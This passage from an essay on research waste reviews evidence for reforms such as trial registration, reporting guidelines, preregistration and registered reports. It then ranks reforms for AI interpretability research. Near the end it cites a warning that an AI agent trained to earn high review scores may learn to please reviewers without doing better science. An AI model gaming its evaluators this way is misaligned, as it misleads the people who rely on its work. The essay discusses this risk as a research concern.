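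*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials behind the approval of neuropsychiatric drugs before and after the law, and its findings are more favourable. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law and for all 41 trials subject to it.

The same study found that before the law, 17 of the 29 trials without a positive result either went unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation. After the law, this was true of one of the six such trials. With so few trials, chance alone would produce an improvement at least this large about 8% of the time. The trials supported successful drug applications, so their sponsors were already dealing with the regulator and may have been unusually careful to comply.

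*Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that the median delay in posting results also fell, from 29 months in 2007 to 10 months in 2020. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because recent trials that will post late had not yet posted when the researchers collected the data.

The FDA has recently put more pressure on sponsors. On 30 March 2026, it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing trial results, asking them to comply voluntarily. The law firm King & Spalding reports that 29.6% of the trials in the agency's analysis were missing results. This is lower than the 36% from 2019, but the agency did not say which years it had examined, so the figures may not be comparable. Formal action is still on a much smaller scale. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the most recent noncompliance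 letters went to two companies in October.

### Reporting guidelines

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a paper must state so that others can judge and use it. The best known is CONSORT, which dates from 1996 and covers randomised trials. Its items include a diagram that accounts for every participant from recruitment to analysis. Researchers normally have this information already, so following the guideline takes little more than the time to write it down.

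In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, the share of papers with such a diagram rose from 17% (5 of 30) before 2000 to 56% (14 of 25) afterwards.

The largest review of CONSORT's effect is a 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues. It combined 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials and compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in how many papers adequately described how researchers had concealed the next patient's treatment assignment: 45% in endorsing journals, compared with 22% elsewhere.

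Journals were not randomly assigned to endorse CONSORT, and few of the evaluations adjusted for other differences between journals. A journal with careful editors may be more likely both to endorse a checklist and to publish complete reports. Endorsement can also mean anything from a sentence in the instructions for authors to an editor who sends back incomplete papers. A modest benefit is therefore plausible, but the review does not establish its size. More than half of the papers in endorsing journals still left out a detail readers need to judge whether a trial was fair.

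### Reviewing earlier evidence first

Funders and ethics committees can ask researchers to review the existing evidence before starting a new trial, so that less research is wasted on poorly chosen questions.

Cumulative meta-analysis shows when earlier trials had already answered a question. The analyst adds trials in order of publication and recalculates the combined result each time. In the simplest version, each trial counts in proportion to its precision:

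combined effect = Σ(x / s²) / Σ(1 / s²)

standard error = 1 / √Σ(1 / s²)

Here x is a trial's estimate of the effect and s is its standard error. Suppose each trial finds that a drug reduces the risk of death by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 4, so no single trial is statistically significant. After three trials, the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 9.5 points, which excludes zero. Researchers who looked only at their own trial would still think the question was open.

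*Against Research Waste* (Blaine, Brunnhuber and Lund, 2021) describes several cases in which researchers kept running trials after earlier ones had answered the question. By 1977, trials had provided enough evidence that the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase protects heart function after a heart attack, but over the next 11 years more than 30,000 patients took part in trials that compared it with a placebo. By 1994, researchers had enough evidence that aprotinin reduces bleeding in heart surgery, but trials in the following decade enrolled more than 4,000 further patients.

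The most extreme case concerns statins, which lower cholesterol. A 2021 study counted more than 2,000 redundant trials in mainland China since 2008 and estimated that they had led to over 3,000 extra major cardiac events and 600 deaths.

These dates were identified in hindsight. An analyst who tests for significance after every new trial has several chances of a false positive, so the first significant combined result doesn't necessarily settle the question. A review may also settle one outcome and leave others open. The aprotinin trials answered a question about bleeding, which is narrower than whether patients were better off overall. Neither point could justify thousands of further trials of the same comparison.

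It is less clear that requiring a review would have stopped them. Blaine and colleagues cite a study of two groups of funded trials, in which 42 of 47 applications in the first group and all 37 in the second referred to a systematic review. But in each group, fewer than 12% used information from the review to plan or design the trial.

Research on the pain caused by injecting the anaesthetic propofol shows the same problem. A review in 2000 concluded that a small dose of lidocaine was the best way to prevent it. By 2014, researchers had published 136 more studies, and 73% of them cited the review. Most of the researchers evidently knew about the review, so a rule that only required a citation would have changed little.

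This is good evidence that redundant trials exist and that citing a review doesn't prevent them. None of it compares funders that require applicants to use a review with funders that don't, so the effect of a stricter requirement is unknown.

### Preregistration in psychology

Preregistration in psychology works much like trial registration, but it usually covers the analysis in more detail. Committing to one analysis stops a researcher from quietly running ten and reporting the best, but only if the plan is specific and someone checks the paper against it.

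*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on checks the Institute for Replication did for the journal Psychological Science. In total, 67 independent teams examined 64 articles from 2024 and 2025, about 44% of those eligible. Fifty of the 67 team reports covered an article with at least one preregistered study. In 42 of these 50 reports (84%), the published analysis departed from the preregistered plan, and in 17 the article disclosed none of the departures.

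Of the 25 preregistered articles that mentioned no departure from their plans, 17 (68%) had at least one, so readers can't assume that an article followed its plan just because it mentions no departure.

Departing from the plan can be better than following it, such as when researchers discover that the planned model doesn't suit the data. Disclosing the change lets readers judge whether it was justified.

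Counting departures can also make vague plans look good, because researchers can't depart from a plan on a choice it leaves open. More than 90% of the plans named the statistical model, the primary outcome and the sample size or a power calculation. Fewer than half described how the researchers would clean the data, and fewer than 10% specified a correction for testing several hypotheses. Researchers whose plans didn't describe data cleaning could have tried several ways of doing it and still followed their plans.

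These figures describe how psychologists use preregistration, but they don't measure whether it makes findings more reliable. Measuring that would require comparing preregistered studies with similar studies that were not preregistered, which is difficult because researchers who choose to preregister are probably more careful to begin with.

### Registered reports

A registered report goes further, because the journal reviews the question and methods before the results exist. If the journal accepts the plan, it agrees to publish whatever the researchers find, provided they carry out the plan properly. The researchers then gain nothing by searching for a positive result, and the editors can't reject a negative one as uninteresting.

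Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Authors reported that their results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

A simple calculation shows why 96% is suspicious. If journals published every result, the share of positive ones would be

positive share = h × power + (1 − h) × 0.05

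where h is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, power is the chance of detecting a true effect, and 0.05 is the usual rate of false positives. With a power of 80%, the positive share couldn't exceed 80% even if every hypothesis were true. With perfect power, psychologists would have to be right about 96% of their hypotheses to get 96% positive results. The figure for registered reports is much easier to believe, since 80% power and true hypotheses about half the time would give 44%.

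The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap the format caused, because researchers choose whether to submit a registered report and may do so for risky ideas or findings they doubt. Many of the registered reports were replications, which researchers may have expected to fail. But even among the 30 that tested original hypotheses, only half had positive results. Choosing different hypotheses could lower the rate for registered reports, but it wouldn't explain why 96% of ordinary papers had positive results.

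Of the reforms tried in psychology, this one has the clearest link between its mechanism and the measured difference. A lower share of positive results is useful only because readers can see the negative results and because the positive ones have passed a test they could have failed.

### Data and code policies

A journal can encourage authors to share their data and code, reward sharing with a badge on the article, or require sharing for publication.

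In the Psychological Science project, reproducibility depended heavily on what authors shared. When the teams started from the final dataset, which the authors had already cleaned and from which they had removed any excluded participants, they fully reproduced 58.2% of articles and partly reproduced another 32.8%. When they started from the raw data, they fully reproduced only 28.4% and could not reproduce 37.3% at all.

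Missing materials explain much of the difference. Final datasets were fully available for 74.6% of articles, but raw data and complete data-cleaning scripts were each available for only 46.3%. Checks that start from the final data therefore cannot detect mistakes the researchers made earlier.

The teams found coding errors or inconsistencies in the reported statistics in about 63% of articles. Most were minor, but about a quarter of all the articles had at least one problem that could have affected the estimates or their interpretation, though not necessarily enough to make the conclusions wrong.

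The teams fully reproduced 87.5% of articles from the final data when there was a clear README file explaining how to run the code, compared with about 49% when the README was unclear or missing. Only 16 articles had a clear README, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that authors who write good instructions may also write better code.

It is hard to tell whether the journal has improved. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* (2020) tested 25 Psychological Science articles from 2014 and 2015 that had earned a badge for sharing data. The researchers reproduced the selected results in 36% of the articles without help and in another 24% with help from the original authors. The 58.2% from 2024 and 2025 is higher than 36%, but the earlier estimate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and the two projects used different tests.

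Reproducibility rates seem to be higher at journals with stricter data and code sharing policies. In *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research*, Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2026) examined 110 articles from leading journals that require such sharing. They reproduced over 85% of the published claims. When they changed the analyses in reasonable ways, 72% of the statistically significant estimates remained significant.

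The gap between 85% and 58.2% could come entirely from a difference in units, since the first figure counts claims and the second counts whole articles. If each claim had an 85% chance of being reproducible, independently of the others, about 52% of articles with four claims would reproduce in full. The disciplines also differ in their data and methods, so the gap does not measure the effect of a mandatory policy.

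### Large replication projects

Replication projects measure reliability more than they directly improve it. They correct individual findings and could in theory make authors more careful, because authors know that someone may check their work.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, Nature, 2026) is one of the largest replication studies. It tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Counting each paper once, 49.3% replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. Another 9.7% gave a significant result with the opposite pattern, and most of the rest showed no significant effect. Counting each claim separately, 55.1% replicated.

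The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The share of variation that one measure explains in the other (the square of the correlation) therefore fell from about 6% to 1%. If the original effects were as large as reported, the replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect them, so small samples can't explain most of the failures. But if the true correlation was only 0.10, detecting it as reliably as a correlation of 0.25 would take about six times as many participants.

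Some shrinkage was inevitable because the team chose only positive results, and a study that happens to overestimate an effect is more likely to get one. The sample also became less random because replicators started work on only 198 of the 1,500 randomly selected papers, depending on who was available and what was feasible.

In the Nature study, the replication rate did not change significantly with the year of publication. *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor and Nax, 2026) compared 31 replication projects and also found no overall trend over time. These are weak tests of the reforms, because many of the original papers were published before the reforms or in their early years.

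More recent papers may replicate more often. Transparent Replications reports a high replication rate, though two studies largely failed to replicate, one probably because it lacked statistical power. But there is no matching sample of older papers from the same journals, so the high rate could reflect which journals the project covers.

López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies like those in the Nature project and found that an original study and a single replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Methods that combined the two and corrected for bias in the original gave evidence of some effect in 59.2–81.3% of pairs, with estimates much closer to the replication than to the original. Many of the original claims may therefore be true but exaggerated, which a count of failed replications would not show.

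### How much of the evidence is causal

In *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (2025), Dudda, Kormann and colleagues searched for every study up to August 2023 that tested a way to make research more reproducible or replicable. They screened over 36,000 records and found 105 such studies, mostly in medicine and the social sciences. Nearly half examined the policies of journals or funders.

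Only 15 of the 105 measured reproducibility, replicability or something closely related, such as statistical errors. The other 90 measured a substitute, such as whether authors shared data or completed a checklist. Articles can do well on a substitute without being reproducible. In the Psychological Science project, authors shared their final data for three-quarters of the articles, but the teams could fully reproduce far fewer from the raw data.

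Six studies were randomised. Thirty had no comparison group, and another 27 compared groups at a single point in time, so more than half of the studies could not show that the measure caused any difference. Many popular proposals had no evidence. Of the 69 possible measures Dudda and colleagues had listed in advance, 52 did not appear in any study.

In 60 of the 105 studies, the researchers concluded that the measure had worked. That count is a poor guide to how often such measures work, because it relies on the researchers' own judgement and includes many of the weakly designed studies. Researchers who evaluate a reform may also hope that it succeeds, and studies of reforms can go unpublished.

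The lack of causal evidence doesn't show that the reforms failed. Some reforms work in ways that need little testing. Sharing code, for example, lets other researchers rerun it. Other effects depend on how people respond to a rule, and only a comparison can measure them. The planners of some trials, for instance, cited a review and then ignored it. A journal could run a comparison by randomly assigning submissions to a checklist alone or to a checklist that an editor enforces.

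### Reforms compared

The table gives the most informative figures for each reform. The figures measure different things, so a larger difference in one row does not mean that reform works better. None comes from a randomised comparison.

| Reform | Stage of waste | Size of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Design and publication | Trials with a significant benefit: 57% before, 8% after | Association only; 55 trials, and much else changed at the same time |
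| Laws on posting results | Publication | 64% of US trials posted results, against about 10% of UK university trials with almost no legal duty | Association only; the sponsors differ |
| Reporting guidelines | Report | Concealment adequately described: 45% in endorsing journals, 22% elsewhere | Association only; many studies that mostly agree |
| Evidence review before a new study | Question | Effect unknown; under 12% of funded trials used the review in their design | Good evidence of the problem, none on a stricter rule |
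| Preregistration in psychology | Design | Effect on reliability unknown; 84% of preregistered articles departed from the plan | Descriptive |
| Registered reports | Design and publication | Positive results: 44%, against 96% in ordinary papers | Association only; a large gap with a clear mechanism, but authors choose the format |
| Data and code policies | Report | Effect unknown; 58% of articles fully reproduced from final data and 28% from raw data at one journal | Descriptive |
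| Large replication projects | Design | No clear improvement over time; 49% of papers replicated | Good measure of the problem, weak test of the effect |

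## Which reforms would cut waste most in interpretability

Researchers have rigorously tested few of the reforms tried in medicine and psychology, and apparently none in interpretability. Any ranking therefore has to rest on guesses, but writing them down as numbers shows which guesses affect the ranking.

### A way to rank them

Chalmers and Glasziou's formula multiplies the pass rates for design (d), publication (p) and reporting (r). If a reform raises one of these rates from x to x + Δ, usable output grows by the fraction Δ/x. The same Δ therefore increases output most at the stage with the lowest rate.

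Suppose, for illustration, that d is 40%, p is 70% and r is 60%, so 16.8% of studies are usable. Raising d by ten percentage points would increase that to 21%, a gain of a quarter. Raising r by the same amount would increase it to 19.6%, and raising p would increase it to 19.2%.

A reform also takes time that researchers could have spent on other studies, and it may not work everywhere. Let c be the share of research time it takes, and s the share of studies where the conditions it needs to work hold. Then

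gain in usable output = s × [(1 + Δ/x) × (1 − c) − 1]

If required baselines suited 90% of studies, raised the share of those studies that were well designed from 40% to 55%, and took 5% of their research time, the same total research time would produce about 28% more well-designed studies (0.9 × (55/40 × 0.95 − 1)).

The table applies this to seven reforms, and all its numbers are illustrative. The last three columns give the gain when the weakest stage has a rate of 40% and the other two have rates of 60% and 70%, so the usable share starts at 16.8% in every case.

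| Reform | Assumed gain (points) | Time cost | Studies it suits | Design weakest | Publication weakest | Reporting weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required baselines and null models | Design +15 | 5% | 90% | 28% | 14% | 14% |
| Runnable code with automated checks | Report +15 | 3% | 80% | 17% | 17% | 27% |
| Multiverse reporting | Design +10 | 5% | 60% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| Registry of projects | Publication +10 | 1% | 50% | 7% | 12% | 8% |
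| Registered reports | Design +10, publication +20 | 10% | 10% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Preregistration of confirmatory claims | Design +5 | 1% | 30% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Statements of assumptions | Report +3 | 1% | 70% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

Baselines and runnable code are the top two reforms in all three cases, but they swap places when design is not the weakest stage. The registry ranks higher when publication is the weakest stage, and it would rank first if researchers published fewer than about 28% of their sound studies. Nobody knows that rate for interpretability, so it is worth measuring.

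The ranking also depends on the assumed gains. If required baselines added only 7.5 points, their gain in the first case would fall from 28% to 12%, below the gain from runnable code. The gains can't be added together, because baselines and multiverse reporting would catch some of the same flawed studies.

The formula leaves out the choice of research question, which none of these reforms improves much. Registered reports help the most with it, since reviewers judge the question before anyone runs the experiment. Replication doesn't fit the formula either, because it mainly protects researchers who build on a study.

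### Baselines and null models

Required baselines have the largest assumed gain in the table because the failures they would catch are well documented. SAEs did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests, and automatic tests scored SAE features about as highly on a large random network as on a trained one. These checks usually take little compute. Training a control SAE like Korznikov and colleagues' takes about 12 hours on one GPU.

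Brain-imaging software already included the correction for multiple tests, which must have helped the correction spread. Interpretability libraries could similarly run each method on a copy of the model with random weights by default.

A rule requiring researchers to include a simple baseline can't make them try hard to improve it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the apparent gains from SAEs vanished only after they had worked on the baseline. Shared benchmarks help because someone who wants the baseline to win can tune it once for everybody.

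### Runnable code

*The Story is Not the Science* gives the best figures on how long checking takes. Human reviewers spent an average of 2.2 hours per research output, and 3.35 hours on those written by people. MechEvalAgent, an AI agent, usually took less than 30 minutes for AI-generated work and about an hour for human work. Checking 300 human-written interpretability papers for a conference would therefore take human reviewers about 1,000 hours, or an agent about 300.

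Experience in computer security suggests that the timing of the check matters. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, cite a study of nearly 750 machine learning papers from four leading security conferences. Only 40% came with code or other materials, and 44% of those materials ran, so about 18% of the papers had working materials. Committees that evaluate such materials had brought no statistically significant improvement.

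At most venues, this kind of evaluation is optional and happens after acceptance, so authors lose nothing by skipping it. The 15-point gain in the table assumes a check that can affect whether a paper is accepted, and a voluntary badge might achieve very little.

### Verifiability without reproduction

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that when authors can't release their code or model, conferences should instead demand verifiability, meaning evidence that reviewers can check without repeating the whole experiment. A conference could introduce the proposal's two levels one at a time.

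At the first level, authors submit the logs of their main experiments with the paper. The logs record details such as dataset size, training settings, compute used and final scores. Reviewers check that the logs match the paper.

The second level covers the scoring. Authors supply the model's raw outputs, the correct answers, and the code that turns them into a score, preferably in an anonymous online notebook. One reviewer reads the code, runs it, and compares the result with the paper. In a small test, five experienced reviewers took about 5 minutes on a short script and 45 minutes to an hour on a longer one.

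The conference would rate each paper as consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable, and publish the rating. Authors could ask for an exemption, for example because their data are private, and reviewers would judge the reason. Later authors could then separate their comparisons with checked papers from those with unchecked ones.

Publishing results for each prompt would suit interpretability well, including work on closed models. A company could release the circuit's and the full model's scores on every prompt without releasing any weights, and readers could then recalculate faithfulness however they preferred. When Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, its faithfulness score rose substantially if they divided the circuit's score by the full model's on each prompt before averaging. With a file of results for each prompt, anyone could find such a difference in minutes.

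The checks have limits because authors can forge the output files, and logs don't reliably show whether test data leaked into training. Hicsonmez and colleagues accept this but say the scheme would at least make fraud harder and less excusable.

Keita and Homan propose a stronger guarantee, in which a program monitors the experiment as it runs and an independent service signs a record of the code, settings and results. The researchers running the experiment never hold the signing key, so they can't alter the record later. The service also logs every monitored run, including failed ones, so readers can see how many of these attempts lay behind the reported result, but it can't detect runs made without the monitoring program.

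For interpretability, the count of runs is probably the most useful part of a signed record, because the documented problems are mostly weak controls and selective reporting rather than invented numbers. A signed record doesn't show whether a result means anything. The figures showing brain activity in a dead salmon would have passed this check, because the scanner did produce them.

### Multiverse reporting and stated assumptions

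Three runs with different samples, plus tests of the two or three settings most likely to change the answer, would catch many unstable claims about circuits. Few papers need as many specifications as Mahale's 15,840. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed ten GPU-hours per circuit, so three runs at that rate would take 30 GPU-hours. The table lists a smaller gain for this reform than for baselines because some instability is harmless, as when different circuits do the same job.

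The statements of assumptions that Lin and Liu want rank near the bottom because readers can often discount an overstated causal claim. The statements take very little time to write, though, so their low rank is no reason to leave them out.

### Funded replication

Whether a replication saves more time than it takes depends on how many teams would otherwise build on a bad result. Suppose each team using a paper will spend 300 hours on follow-up work, a serious flaw would waste half of that time, and a replication has a 10% chance of exposing such a flaw. The expected saving is 15 hours per team. A 25-hour replication is then worthwhile if at least two teams depend on the paper, while a 200-hour replication requires at least 14.

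For the few papers that many teams use, funded replication probably ranks just behind baselines and runnable code as a way to cut waste. For most other papers, it isn't worth the money. Computing can add thousands of dollars to the cost of each replication.

One reader of *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* suggested that the existence of a replication group might also encourage authors to tell more of the full story in their original papers. This could reduce waste more than the replications themselves, but nobody has measured it. The replication project is also considering letting the community vote on which papers to replicate, which would reduce its selection bias.

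### Preregistration trials in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have already tried the registered-report format. The first trial was a small workshop, CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019). VisionBib's bibliography page *Journals starting with prer* lists seven papers from it.

A larger pilot followed at NeurIPS. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) argued that because the usual system rewards authors for beating the best existing score, negative results go unreported and other groups unknowingly repeat the work. The pilot's proceedings, published by PMLR as *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 completed papers. The organisers called the pilot a success in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*, their description of the next round.

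That round, in 2021, went less well. The workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals. Authors had until the following spring to run their experiments and submit the results. Reviewers would judge these mainly on whether the authors had tried in good faith to follow the plan. The published volume has only three papers with results, according to dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021). The one proposal about interpretability, on how to evaluate methods that score the importance of a model's inputs, isn't among them.

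The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, run out of time or lost interest. The list of proposals is at least a tiny inception cohort, and it shows that a promise of publication doesn't ensure that the work gets finished. The promise was also modest, since these teams were offered a place in a workshop volume, while psychologists who submit a registered report can get a normal journal article.

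*On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (Massacci, 2026) proposes a way for software engineering to deal with unfinished plans. A conference would review and publish a research proposal, and the following year anyone, not just the original authors, could submit a shorter report of the results. Interpretability researchers could use this for experiments that many people want to see but nobody has time to run.

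Registered reports suit only a small share of interpretability work, so the table uses an assumed share of 10%. At the 2021 workshop, more than seven months passed between the deadline for proposals and the deadline for results. That wait is acceptable for testing whether SAEs beat probes, but too long for testing a claim about a company's newest model.

#### Preregistration without reviewers

Ordinary preregistration is much faster because nobody has to approve the plan. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) used plain text files for its plans, which the researchers committed to a public code repository before each pilot experiment. The repository's history recorded the date of each commit.

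A plan for computational work also needs to allow for tuning. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that researchers declare the range of settings they will search, or the procedure for choosing among them. In a circuit study, the plan could name the ablation, the measure of success, the threshold and the number of seeds, and leave the search for the circuit open.

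Researchers seem to like pre-registration. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) reports interviews about a pre-registration protocol for studies that train predictive models, and all but one participant saw benefits. Four said it would discourage people from choosing outcomes or measures after seeing the results. But one pointed out that the best measure may become clear only once the model exists.

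Preregistration's weak point is that researchers police themselves. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a preregistered study with 60 training runs, planned not to look at any results until every run had finished. But its software evaluated each run as it ended, so the researchers saw outcomes early. They then corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448 before reaching their verdict. They disclosed all this and reported that they hadn't changed the scientific plan in response to the results, but a less candid team could have left out the early look and the correction.

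*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that conferences and journals require authors to say whether they preregistered and, if not, why. Reviewers would also ask how many configurations the authors had tried. Psychologists often depart from their preregistered plans, so this would probably help only if someone compared each paper with its plan. An AI agent could do this cheaply.

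### A registry and a place for loose results

A registry of projects could start from lists that fellowships already publish. It needs only two more fields, one for what happened and one for where to find the result. Clinical trial registers became common partly because journals and laws required them, and even then about a third of the US trials that DeVito and colleagues checked had posted no results. Fellowships and funders can enforce reporting more simply by asking for the two fields before they make the last payment.

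Lan and colleagues propose a more ambitious reform called continuous reviewing. Ordinary peer review ends when a conference accepts a paper, but their platform would keep collecting criticisms, replications, failed extensions and half-finished experiments afterwards. In one of their examples, a researcher retested the IOI circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but reported this in a forum comment that someone reading only the paper would never see.

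The platform has three parts:

- **Experiment pages.** Researchers upload results of any size, with code, and others can comment on them or continue the work. The site records who contributed what, so that a replication or a small correction earns visible credit.
- **Living guidelines.** Anyone can propose a rule, such as a test that every circuit paper should run, and others argue for or against it with links to experiments. The rules stay open to revision, unlike a printed standard.
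- **Claim tracking.** Each claim links to the particular results and assumptions behind it. If one of these fails, the site marks the claim as doubtful and alerts the people who follow it.

Claim tracking could have helped research on SAEs. Suppose a page for the claim "SAE features reflect what the model learned in training" had listed high scores for automatic descriptions as support. When Heap and colleagues found similar scores on random networks, everyone relying on that claim would have received a warning.

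Lan and colleagues would also let software calculate how likely each claim is to be true from the strength of its support. They say these scores would only be suggestions for people to verify. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because a probability can look precise even when someone guessed the inputs.

The platform's main obstacle is attracting users. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it has none yet, and researchers can already post for free on other forums. Unless a funder pays for replications there or a conference recognizes contributions, it could become another site that researchers have to search. A registry with two extra fields would achieve less, but it doesn't need a community to form first.

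### Objections to reform

#### The field is young and exploratory

Rules might entrench bad practices. If conferences had set a standard for SAEs in early 2024, they might well have chosen reconstruction scores, and many weak SAEs would have passed. Lan and colleagues agree that the field benefited from starting without set rules, but think researchers now have enough experience to begin drafting guidelines. They also argue that if researchers wait, the literature will become larger, messier and harder to organise.

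Both points are reasonable if the rules concern controls rather than preferred measures. Checking what a method finds in a random network was a sensible control for saliency maps in 2018 and still is for SAEs. Papers labelled exploratory could skip most requirements, provided their abstracts don't claim to have found a mechanism.

#### Checklists breed false confidence

Keita and Homan point out that a researcher who invented the results can tick every box on a checklist. Honest authors also leave out details. In a survey they cite of 400 papers from two AI conferences, no paper documented everything a reader would need to reproduce the work. Lan and colleagues warn against treating a passed checklist as proof of quality.

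Checklists should ask for evidence where possible. Asking for a null model's score requires authors to run an experiment, whereas they can simply tick a box that asks whether they compared against one. This is another reason to prioritize baselines and runnable code over statements of assumptions, which authors can copy from a template.

#### Experiments are cheap to repeat

Experiments on small models take little computing, and Trott tested 36 such models on a laptop. Wasted computing is often a smaller loss than wasted time. A researcher who repeats somebody else's dead end may lose weeks of work, and a reader can't repeat an experiment if the paper leaves out the settings. Low computing costs also strengthen the case for reform, because they make it hard to justify skipping extra seeds and random-weight controls.

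#### Models change faster than journals

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this problem in papers that test language models in areas such as medicine, law and education. They found 18,574 such papers and could place the models in 12,668 of them on an index of AI capability. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, and the gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

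The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers didn't give test dates, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The study also didn't cover interpretability, where researchers often choose an old model on purpose.

Still, a finding about last year's model may be out of date before a journal publishes it. Lan and colleagues reply that general methods such as activation patching and steering outlast any one model, so guidelines for them will too. Runnable code is a more practical answer, because another team can apply it to the new model. The objection applies most to registered reports and very little to the reforms at the top of the table.

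### More papers and faster checks

AI agents add to research waste, but they also speed up checking. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *The Story is Not the Science*, and agents can now produce whole studies. Checking each 2025 submission for even five minutes would take about 1,800 hours, and checking each for an hour would take more than 21,000. Human reviewers can't do that in addition to their present work.

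Agents could do the first pass of checking, since they are good at tedious jobs such as running every script and comparing the numbers with the paper. In *The Story is Not the Science*, however, MechEvalAgent missed 20 of the problems that human reviewers found. In one, a figure presented as an average over a whole task came from a single part of it. The paper recommends leaving judgments about novelty and framing to people. It also says that passing MechEvalAgent's checks doesn't guarantee quality, though a failed check points to something specific to fix.

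Training newcomers can also spread the reviewing load. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which analyses AI research and peer review as a game in which each side adapts to the other, cites a conference experiment that recruited and guided novice reviewers, whose reviews compared well with those of the usual pool. The paper also warns that people disagree substantially about what makes a review good, so an agent trained to earn high review scores may learn to please reviewers without doing better science. It proposes registered reports as a possible remedy because they reward a study's plan instead of its outcome, but presents this as a hypothesis.

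Agents also make recorded failures more useful. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* kept a permanent catalogue of every idea the project tried, with compulsory notes on what the team learned from those it abandoned. Before starting on a new idea, an agent searches the catalogue to check whether that idea has already failed. An agent can search hundreds of entries every time, which a person might not bother to do. A field-wide registry could work in the same way, and would become more useful as agents ran more of the experiments.

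### Who could require what

| Reform | Who could require it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines and null models | Conferences | Ask for the null model's score beside the main result, or a reason for leaving it out |
| Runnable code | Conferences and funders | Run it before acceptance, or make its release a condition of the grant |
| Logs and result files | Conferences and companies | Ask for them at submission, even when the model is closed |
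| Multiverse reporting | Conferences and regulators | Ask for repeated runs when a claim names particular components |
| Replication | Funders | Pay for checks of the most-used papers |
| Preregistration and registered reports | Conferences and journals | Ask whether a plan exists, or accept some papers on the plan alone |
| Statements of assumptions | Conferences | Add them to the submission form for causal claims |
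| Registry | Funders and fellowships | Ask for the outcome of each project before the final payment |

Conferences have the most power on this list, but much interpretability work appears on company blogs and forums that no conference controls. Funders can influence some of that work. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders make grants conditional on full reporting and pay for access to current models, which would remove one reason researchers test old ones.

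Companies would mostly have to set rules for themselves. The easiest rule would be to release the scores for each prompt whenever they publish a finding about a closed model.

Regulators have reason to intervene when a company uses an account of a model's internals as evidence that the model is safe or lawful. Lan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output, but doesn't say how to achieve it. A regulator that accepted a circuit as part of meeting this requirement could ask whether the circuit still holds under other defensible settings, as Mahale did.
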